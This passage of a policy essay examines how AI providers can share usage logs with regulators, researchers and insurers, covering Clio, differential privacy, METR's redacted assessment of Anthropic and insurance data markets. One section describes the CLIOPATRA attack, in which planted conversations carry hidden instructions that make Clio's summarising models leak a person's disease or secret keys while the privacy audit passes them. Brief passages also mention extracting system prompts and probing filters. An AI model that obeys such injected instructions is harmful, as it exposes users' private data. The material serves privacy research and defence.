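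OpenAI complied, and in March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs as evidence, arguing that OpenAI had violated court orders and failed to preserve other logs. The court was still ruling on motions in the case in October.

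### How Clio summarises conversations

A provider can often describe how people use its model without letting anybody outside read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this with a system it now calls Anthropic Insights. If Clio analysed the refund agent's conversations, it would work as follows:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wants, leaving out identifying details. The shopper's conversation might become "get a refund for a faulty kitchen appliance". Ordinary software records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
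2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the ones that are closest together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
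5. A final model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5. It removes any that score 1 or 2, which could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

Clio then sorts the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy with 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 broad categories; random guessing would have got 5% right. It scored 84% on a separate set about harmful topics, which matter more to a regulator. The researchers attribute some of the drop to the test data, because Claude tended to avoid writing convincing harmful conversations.

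They also checked 5,000 real conversations for private information. It appeared in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the final descriptions. An AI model did the checking, so the result depends on that model's accuracy. It was 98% accurate on a separate test, but many of the private details in that test were fairly obvious, such as names and addresses.

Clio is good at showing what people use a model for, but Tamkin and colleagues say it can't identify rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. To find particular offenders, Anthropic's safety staff use a version with less privacy protection. It omits the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and lets staff link results to individual accounts.

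Clio is also a poor source for incident rates. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one, and that the group descriptions tend to overstate problems. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is.

### An attack on Clio's summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could make a system like Clio reveal what someone had told a chatbot. The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset.

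The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn what disease the target has. If Clio publishes only groups of at least 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 that resemble the target's. The target's conversation then brings the group to 50, which is just large enough to publish. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions that tell Clio's models to include the disease in the group's description.

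With Claude models and 1,000 other conversations, the best version of the attack identified the disease of 39 out of 100 targets. An AI model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone got 22 right. A more cautious version of the attack guessed only when a published description named a disease, and all 17 of its guesses were right. Clio's final audit flagged none of the 163 leaks that Annamalai and colleagues tested across four families of models, and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. The auditing model's stated reason was that ages and symptoms were too general to identify anyone, although the combination can identify a person.

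Businesses are also vulnerable. In a test on 100 coding conversations, the attack extracted 56 secret access keys. Extraction was easier than it would normally be because each conversation included an instruction for the model to reproduce the key exactly.

The attack was much less effective on larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations, it worked on only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Random sampling makes the attack harder still. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. The target's own conversation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, however many the attacker plants. But this protection would disappear if a law required providers to analyse all their traffic.

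Anthropic had a lab at Imperial College London try to identify users from summaries it planned to publish in August 2026. In two weeks, the lab identified no one, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considered planted conversations too impractical to be a serious risk, partly because outsiders don't know a study's questions or dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues object that the outside researchers who design a study, or people they know, could have that information. They argue that only a mathematical guarantee would be enough. One of them, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop a rival system that offers such a guarantee.

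Even ordinary totals can reveal more than a provider intends. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the provider hides the "high" category because it is too small, readers can work out that it contains exactly one conversation.

### How differential privacy works

The guarantee that Annamalai and colleagues have in mind is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that no single conversation can affect them much. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, the rival system, give the standard definition. Let *x* be a set of conversations and *x*′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*:

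Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and it can be zero for simple counts. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including the shopper's conversation makes any published result at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether she used the agent.

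Adding or removing one conversation changes a count of conversations by 1. To protect the count, the provider can add noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a scale of 1/ε. The chance that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is e^(−ε*t*). Setting this to 5% gives *t* = ln(20)/ε, so when ε is 0.1, the noisy count is within about 30 of the true count 95% of the time.

| True count | What the noise protects | Noise in 95% of cases | Size relative to the count |
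|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 uses | One conversation | ±30 | 0.06% |
| 8 incidents | One conversation | ±30 | 375% |
| 50,000 uses | A customer with 1,000 conversations | ±30,000 | 60% |
| 40 million uses | A customer with 1,000 conversations | ±30,000 | 0.075% |

The noise hardly affects the count of 50,000 uses, but it makes the incident count too inaccurate to use. The published figure could be anywhere from −22 to 38, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the agent had failed 8 times, 30 times or never. Combining data from many customers helps with common failures, since noise of ±30 would hardly affect a total of 8,000, but not with a failure that has happened only a few times across all of them.

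Noise that hides one conversation doesn't hide a business that has many. Removing a retailer with 1,000 conversations changes the count by 1,000, so protecting the retailer takes 1,000 times as much noise. A provider could still publish accurate totals for a large industry, but not for a small one. If an insurer needs one shop's usage, noise that hid the shop would also hide the number the insurer wants. The shop can agree to share that number, and noise of ±30 would protect each of its shoppers without affecting the price of insurance.

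Privacy loss adds up when a provider answers several questions about the same conversations. Ten counts with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1, which could make some results 2.7 times as likely. To keep the total at 0.1, the provider would have to give each count an ε of 0.01, which would increase the noise to ±300. A regulator therefore has to choose its questions carefully.

Urania applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it groups conversations and when it counts keywords in each group. A model then writes a description of each group from its most common keywords, without access to the conversations, so it has no private details to repeat. This method loses some detail, including some of the topics.

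Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. They set ε to 25, a very weak privacy setting, to make the comparison with Clio easier. With Claude models, 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, which is weaker still, the attack was fully accurate against one family of models.

Google has since used Urania with a much stronger privacy setting. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04. They could report, for example, in which countries people most often asked for lighting changes and which artists people mentioned most. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of how complex people's language was, and they left out groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

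Their guarantee applies per conversation, not per person. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, it weakens to 50 × 0.04 = 2, which means that person's conversations could make a result about seven times as likely.

Providers can share usage totals with little risk to privacy. Stein and colleagues point to a precedent in Britain, where payment companies send aggregated data to the national statistics office. Data on rare failures is harder to share safely because somebody has to look at the individual records.

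### Giving investigators access to records

An auditor who wants to know why eight refunds went wrong has to read those eight conversations, but doesn't need to take copies away. In a secure analysis room, which may be a physical room or a remote connection, approved analysts work on computers that the room's operator controls. They can search and read records but can't download them, and staff check the analysts' results before releasing them. Government statistics agencies have long let researchers study confidential records this way. The operator can also mask details the analysts don't need, such as the shopper's name when they are checking a refund against the purchase date.

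Such a room requires secure computers, vetting and staff to check the results, but reading the conversations may be the largest expense. If an auditor samples 10,000 conversations and spends two minutes on each, the work takes about 333 hours. At $60 an hour, that comes to $20,000.

Disputes are also likely if the company under examination runs the secure environment where its data is inspected. In 2024, The New York Times accused OpenAI of destroying data on a machine that OpenAI had supplied for the lawsuit between them. OpenAI said that a change the Times had requested wiped the folders on a temporary drive, and that no actual data was lost. An independent operator would make such disputes easier to settle, but it would hold sensitive data itself.

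Alternatively, outsiders can write the questions and the provider can run them on its own servers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio without seeing any of them. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

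Anthropic found the trial slow and resource-intensive. Its staff reviewed every group description before sharing it and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Badly worded questions were hard to catch because nobody could compare the answers with the conversations. The researchers practised on public conversations, but these were more casual than typical Claude use, so some questions that had worked well on them gave misleading results in the trial. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

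Anthropic gave the researchers considerable freedom to publish, but it made the final decision about which data they received. That may be acceptable for research, but an auditor checking Anthropic's safety claims would need more independence. The trial also excluded business customers, so it provides little evidence of how well this method would work for agents like the retailer's.

An auditor could combine the two methods. Suppose it asks the provider to search the clothes shop's 2 million conversations for refunds paid after a failed order lookup. Having a model read them all would cost about $980 at the rate Tamkin and colleagues estimated. If the model found 500 suspicious refunds, a person could read those conversations in a secure room in about 17 hours. The auditor would still need a random sample of the other conversations to catch failures the search missed.

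### Would more logs mean more surveillance?

People may reasonably object that any stored conversation is available to whoever can later force the company to hand it over. In the Times case, for example, private publishers with a copyright claim obtained 20 million conversations from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit. Police with a warrant may have a stronger claim to a particular person's records, and a government could search a central collection for its critics.

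Providers can share usage totals without storing more conversations, because they can count a conversation and then delete its text. Investigations may require them to keep text they would otherwise have deleted, though providers already keep many conversations for their own reasons, such as detecting misuse.

The law could also restrict how anyone uses the records. US law has long protected individual census answers from subpoenas, and a telemetry law could similarly keep records collected for safety out of lawsuits and criminal cases. But a later government can remove such a protection. Congress suspended census confidentiality in 1942, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

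Conversations are safer when they aren't all stored in one place. If each retailer keeps its own agent's conversations, a court can still demand them, but it must go to each retailer separately, and nobody can search millions of people's conversations at once. This would also slow investigators down, and a retailer may protect its logs less well than a large provider would. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a refund agent. Central storage is easier to justify for detecting attacks that only become visible across many customers, which is why Anthropic began keeping 30 days of text for its most capable models.

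## Trade secrets and security as grounds for withholding data

Privacy law protects the shopper, but the logs also describe the companies involved. The retailer may not want its rivals to read its agent's instructions, and the provider may not want its own rivals to know which industries buy its model. Both may worry that a thief could learn from a record of how the agent failed. Companies often cite trade secrecy and security together, although competitors and criminals usually want different data.

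### What counts as a trade secret

The main US statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers almost any business or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same test.

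Under both laws, a company can tell its employees, suppliers and auditors a trade secret without losing protection, as long as they have a duty to keep it confidential. The same is true of a regulator with that duty. The EU directive also leaves in place any law that requires companies to give information to public authorities in the public interest. Trade-secret law mainly lets a company sue people who steal or leak its information, and it doesn't excuse the company from a legal duty to report.

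Legislators need to settle the terms of confidentiality before companies send any data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing pesticide data the company had given the Environmental Protection Agency while the law promised secrecy, but not for disclosing data it submitted after the law allowed disclosure. A government that wants to publish some AI usage figures should therefore write permission to do so into the law from the start.

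Companies also have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with competition. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could reveal gaps between their written policies and their practices, and that the findings could become evidence in court. That risk is real, but trade-secret law isn't meant to protect developers from it.

### Testing the claim for five kinds of data

| Data | Who would gain most | Would delay remove the harm? | Would aggregation remove the harm? |
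|---|---|---|---|
| Usage by sector | Competing providers | Partly | Only if the total covers enough providers |
| Safeguard trigger rates | Attackers, if the figures are detailed and current | Mostly, once the filter has changed | Yes |
| Model version | Attackers, if the data names the businesses using it | Mostly, once the provider has fixed the fault | Yes, but an insurer needs the version for each policyholder |
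| Customers' system prompts | The customer's competitors, and fraudsters | Not while the prompt is in use | Mostly, but an investigator may need the text |
| Reasoning traces | Competing providers | Partly | Mostly, but an investigator may need the text |

**Usage by sector** is a plausible trade secret. If a provider disclosed that hospitals' use of one model had tripled in six months, a rival would know where to send its sales staff. But Stein and colleagues suggest that publishing some of this information could encourage useful competition, so disclosure that hurts one provider may not hurt the public.

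Publishing only combined totals can still reveal information about individual providers, because there are so few large ones. Suppose three providers handle 50 million, 30 million and 20 million hospital requests a month, and a regulator publishes the total of 100 million. The largest can subtract its own figure and learn that its two rivals handle 50 million between them. With only two providers, each would learn the other's exact figure. Delaying publication helps somewhat. Trout and colleagues expect any advantage from holding private claims data to erode quickly because AI changes so fast, and year-old usage figures would probably be less useful to a rival for the same reason. A regulator could receive current figures from each provider in confidence and publish older totals.

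**Safeguard trigger rates** reveal little to a competitor about how to build a better filter. Attackers often get more direct feedback from the system itself, as when a refund agent either pays or refuses. Published rates are more useful to them when a filter flags messages silently. Suppose a provider normally flags 200 messages a day for a particular kind of attack and publishes daily counts. An attacker could send 1,000 variations of a prompt in one day, see the count rise to 1,150, and conclude that the filter had missed about 50 of them. If the provider instead published only a monthly total of two million flags of all kinds, the attacker could not detect the change.

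The model version is rarely secret from the customer, because the developer usually chooses it by name. A public list of which businesses use a version with a known weakness would help attackers, but an insurer needs that information about its own policyholders. The provider could give each version an arbitrary code. The insurer would then know, for example, that 600 of its 1,000 customers depend on "version 17", without learning how that version works. If a defect appeared, the provider would tell the insurer which code was affected.

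**System prompts** belong to the retailer or its developer, so the provider has no right to disclose them. A competitor could copy months of work from a good prompt, and a fraudster who knew about the $200 limit could ask for $199. The trade secret claim is weaker if shoppers can get the agent to recite its instructions, because information that others can readily find out by proper means isn't a trade secret. US law counts reverse engineering as proper, but it is less clear that tricking a chatbot counts as reverse engineering. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system, sued a competitor for allegedly trying to extract its system prompt this way. Instead of reading the prompt, an insurer can often ask set questions, such as how much the agent can refund without approval.

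The case for secrecy is strongest for **reasoning traces**, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, because a competitor can train its own model on them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. A competitor may not need many traces if they cover well-chosen problems. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 traces from a Google model, using problems selected for difficulty and variety, and roughly doubled its score on a mathematics competition. An investigator who reads eight traces about kettle refunds in a secure room would learn almost nothing that could improve a rival model, but a regulator that downloaded millions of traces would create a much larger risk.

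### When the details could help attackers

Trade-secret law protects a company's investment, so the company can choose to give up that protection. But instructions for defeating a safeguard can harm people outside the company, so it can be right to withhold those instructions for security reasons even if the provider is willing to publish them.

Software security researchers already handle this problem by telling a software's maker about a flaw privately, giving it a fixed period to repair the flaw, often 90 days, and then publishing. The deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the flaw. This is harder with AI because a prompt that tricks one model may also work on others, and nobody can repair every copy of an open model already downloaded. Stein and colleagues say this is why information about misuse needs coordinated sharing. A regulator could immediately send the exact prompt to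 other providers, while telling the public only that hidden instructions had caused agents to pay false refunds.

A central collection of such details would also attract thieves. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and obtained companies' results before publication. The commission later charged nine defendants over a scheme that made more than $4.1 million by trading on those results. In January 2024, intruders got into a system where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept chemical plants' assessments of their own security. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken any data, but warned the plants that they might have done so.

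Private evaluators face the same threat. The nonprofit METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key from it in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident.

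Giving a regulator a copy of a provider's records increases the risk that they will be stolen. If the provider and the regulator each had a 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 4%. If the regulator held records from six providers, a single breach could also expose all six sets. The added risk matters little for monthly request counts, which a thief could hardly use, but it is a good reason not to keep a central library of successful attacks if investigators can read the details on the providers' own systems.

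### What Anthropic let METR see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions.

The approach got a difficult test in autumn 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer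 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

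Readers could still examine the argument from benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. But METR had also relied on evidence that readers couldn't see, so they couldn't check how it got from this wide range to its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

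METR's access to the private version of an August report by Anthropic still let the public learn how close Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI was to twofold, and that the true figure might be higher. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have disclosed this, and METR's staff read both for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The public version described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

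Anthropic doesn't always redact so much. In October, it had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. That review was much lighter and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

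METR's assessment concerned research progress, not how customers use Anthropic's models, so it offers limited evidence about deployment data. A competitor could copy training methods if it learned which ones worked, but knowing how many refunds an agent had handled would not help it build a better model. Anthropic therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to withhold the redacted material than it would have to withhold usage counts or model versions.

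In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for evaluators to "verify" companies' claims, because nobody has agreed on how to measure the risk. Outsiders need the evidence to develop ways of measuring it. This objection is weaker for simple deployment data, such as a count of requests or a model version, because an auditor who confirms these is checking a fact, and readers can understand what the auditor did without seeing the underlying logs.

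A British parliamentary committee has since asked to see the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material but doesn't rule out giving it to a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

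Byrne has the better argument on trade secrets, since giving the committee a confidential copy need not end their protection. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would store the document and who would read it, but White's letter didn't raise either point.

METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest.

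California's SB 53 already limits redactions in the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The description resembles METR's table, except that the developer writes it.

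### Two EU procedures for confidential data

The EU AI Act protects confidentiality by giving authorities the data but restricting what they can do with it. Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and carry out their other duties under the Act. They must secure it adequately and delete it when they no longer need it. The same protection covers what providers of general-purpose models send to the AI Office.

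If the AI Office asked for usage figures by sector, a provider could argue that the request went beyond what was necessary and ultimately challenge it in court, but it couldn't refuse just because the figures were a trade secret. Article 78 has no procedure for providers to propose less sensitive data instead, and it doesn't give researchers or insurers access to any data.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does include such a procedure. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and lets outside researchers study the systemic risks these services create.

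1. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that they can keep the data secure.
2. If the coordinator where the platform is based approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.
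4. A platform that objects must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose.
5. The coordinator has 15 days to decide. The platform can then ask for mediation.

Companies find it harder to refuse all access on grounds of secrecy when they must offer an alternative. Under a similar rule for AI, a provider that objected to releasing reasoning traces might have to offer access to them in a secure room, or labels showing whether the model had detected an error. An insurer pricing policies couldn't use the existing route, however, because it has a commercial interest.

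The procedure has been slow to start. The Digital Services Act took full effect in February 2024, but researchers couldn't apply for this data until detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025. Those rules require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, which helps researchers know what to request. The rules also give coordinators up to 80 working days to act on an application, so the earliest deadlines didn't fall until early 2026.

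Platforms have resisted a simpler duty in the same article, to give researchers access to data that is already public. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. In December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. These cases did not test trade-secret objections, but if platforms obstruct access to public data, they will probably fight harder over confidential data.

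Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a disputed application can take 80 working days plus another 30 days, or about five months, before any mediation. That may be acceptable for a study of how hospitals depend on AI, but it would be far too slow for an investigator trying to stop an agent that is still paying false refunds.

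## Pooled data, exclusive deals and data monopolies

A provider can answer most objections about secrecy, and protect its trade secrets, by sharing data in confidence with one trusted insurer. But that would give the insurer an advantage its rivals couldn't match.

In the earlier example, an insurer that could see usage would charge the clothes shop $135,000 and the furniture shop $6,750, while an insurer that couldn't would charge each $70,875. If the provider sent usage data to only one insurer, that insurer could charge the furniture shop $13,500, twice the fair price, and still be far cheaper than its rivals. It could leave the clothes shop to those rivals, who would lose money insuring it at $70,875. After a few years of losses, the rivals would probably stop insuring AI agents, and the favoured insurer could raise its prices.

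### Who could control the data

A provider could cause this problem by signing an exclusive deal with an insurer or by selling insurance itself. Trout and colleagues say that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, a figure they take from a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 US business decision-makers and weighted the answers by each company's scale. They estimated that Anthropic had 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The total of 88% measures spending rather than deployments. Menlo has also invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025).

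Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025), which used a different sample, put the three companies' combined share at 76%, down from 90% a year earlier, with OpenAI leading at 55%. The two sources differ on which company leads, but both suggest that one exclusive deal could cover a large part of the market.

If each of the three providers chose a different insurer, a shop that changed models might also have to change insurers. Each insurer's customers would all depend on one provider's models, which would maximize the insurer's accumulation risk.

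Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already have captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Tesla goes further and sells car insurance to its customers. It gives each car a daily safety score based on how its owner drives, and uses up to 30 days of scores to set the next month's premium.

Tesla's data hasn't yet made its insurance business a success. According to S&P Global, claims took up 100.4% of Tesla's premiums in 2025, compared with 61.5% for US private car insurance as a whole. This is an imperfect test of the data, because Tesla doesn't use the score to set premiums in California. One subsidiary, which does most of its business in Texas, cut its ratio from 115.3% in 2023 to 66.7% in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry* (2026). But the score can't explain all of the improvement, because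 the California and Illinois subsidiary has improved too. Coverager's *Tesla’s licensed carriers report Q2 2026 results* puts that subsidiary's ratio, including the cost of handling claims, at 94.5% in the first half of 2026, down from 133.6% a year earlier.

The arrangement can harm competitors even if its results are poor. A carmaker can accept losses on insurance if cheap cover helps it sell cars, and an AI provider could do the same to increase paid use of its models. An insurer that sells only insurance couldn't keep matching their prices.

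Tesla has since let other insurers use some of its data. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade launched a policy that charges about 50% less for miles driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026). Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount* reports that outside insurers couldn't previously get this data, and that Lemonade, once it had access, offered drivers a bigger discount than Tesla's own.

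But the rival, Lemonade, still depends on Tesla. It gets the data, with the customer's permission, through an interface that Tesla controls, and it justifies its discount with Tesla's own figures on self-driving safety. Tesla's *Announcements and Changelog* shows that the company began charging for the interface in 2025 and added a count of self-driving miles that December, for newer cars only. Tesla calls this count the "only verifiable and authoritative source" of such data. If Tesla removed the count or raised the price, Lemonade would have no good substitute.

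A large insurer could also gain control by keeping its claims data to itself. Trout and colleagues explain that insurers usually benefit from secrecy in new types of insurance, because the first company to understand a risk can sell cover that nobody else knows how to price. Its accurate prices attract more customers, and their claims give it more data to improve those prices.

A data broker could become powerful by being convenient. If 50 insurers each wanted data from the same three providers, they would need 150 direct connections. A broker would need only 53, one to each insurer and provider. Once everyone relied on the broker, it could raise its fees or refuse to serve a new insurer.

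Verisk, one of the brokers that bought General Motors' driving data, already has a similar position in US insurance. It owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which supplies insurers with standard policy wording and estimates of expected claims. Beinsure's *Verisk expands insurance AI integrations with Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Quick and Claude* (2026) describes how Verisk now distributes some of this material through AI assistants. CSIS reports that most insurers that filed for AI exclusions used ISO's templates, and that Verisk is considering new ones for AI agents. If Verisk also controlled access to AI usage data, it would influence which AI losses insurers cover and what they charge.

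### How quickly AI data loses its value

Trout and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep a data monopoly for long, because AI data "depreciates in months rather than years". This is a good argument about some kinds of data but not others.

| Data | How quickly it goes out of date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a model version | Months | The provider replaces the version |
| A customer's usage | Months | Usage grows and changes |
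| Cost of a claim | Years | Legal fees and compensation change slowly |
| Which safeguards prevent losses | Varies | Human approval of large payments stays useful, but a filter for one attack may not |
| Live access to a provider's records | Not while the contract lasts | New records keep replacing old ones |

The argument applies well to failure rates and usage figures. Trout and colleagues note that claims can take a year or more to affect how insurers assess risk, and usage can change as fast as models do. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT message volume grew eightfold in a year, so an insurer with last year's count might badly underestimate a customer's exposure.

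No single company is likely to monopolise data on claim costs. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers estimate AI losses using decades of claims from similar risks, such as professional negligence, and many insurers have such records. This approach helps established insurers more than start-ups.

Frequent model updates can also make a large insurer's advantage harder to overcome. Suppose a provider replaces each model version after six months, and insured businesses handle 400 million conversations with it in that time. If one conversation in 200,000 leads to a claim, there would be 2,000 claims. An insurer with 40% of the market would see 800 of them, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 7%. An insurer with 1% would see 20, and its estimate could be off by 44%. The small insurer would need 20 years to collect 800 claims if the model never changed, but it has to start again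 with each new version.

This example somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a new version may fail in many of the same ways as the old one. Small insurers can also test agents directly, at a cost that doesn't depend on market share. But tests are poor at finding rare failures, and a large claims record helps most with those.

The argument that ageing data limits monopoly power is weakest for live access. The faster data goes out of date, the more an insurer needs a continuous supply, and the more valuable an exclusive contract with a provider becomes. A secret archive of old failure rates would threaten competition much less.

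### Why voluntary pooling stalls

Insurers could solve the small insurer's problem by pooling their claims. In the example, pooling all 2,000 claims would let any member estimate the failure rate to within about 4%. The small insurer's margin of error is 44% on its own claims and the large insurer's is 7%, so the large insurer would gain much less accuracy, and it would lose its advantage. It therefore has the least reason to join, even though its data would improve the pool's estimate the most.

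Trout and colleagues argue that even large insurers should join, because better data would expand the market enough to make up for narrower profit margins. They cite cyber insurance as a warning, because it covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach among businesses that have it. They blame this partly on insurers' failure to share data, but also on inconsistent policy wording and a slow start on minimum security standards, so it isn't clear how much pooling alone would have helped.

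Insurers may also prefer to keep some information out of a pool. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, acknowledges that critics have found insurers encouraging policyholders to hide information to avoid liability. The best evidence is the earlier example of cyber insurers' lawyers preventing hacked companies from seeing findings. Trout and colleagues cite research on this by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, who interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators and found that lawyers often limited what investigators wrote down so that a plaintiff couldn't later use it in court. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but it is a serious problem for any voluntary pool, because findings that were never written down would be missing from it.

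Experts disagree about whether the law should intervene. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", as CSIS reports. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Several insurers have begun selling AI cover without government help. But Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will do much to make AI safer, want regulators to require standardised collection of incident data. Trout is more optimistic about insurers but also thinks disclosure laws are necessary.

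Abraham and Sharkey could be right about the market, but a growing market doesn't guarantee that insurers will share what they learn. Cyber insurance grew for about two decades before major insurers agreed to pool claims data.

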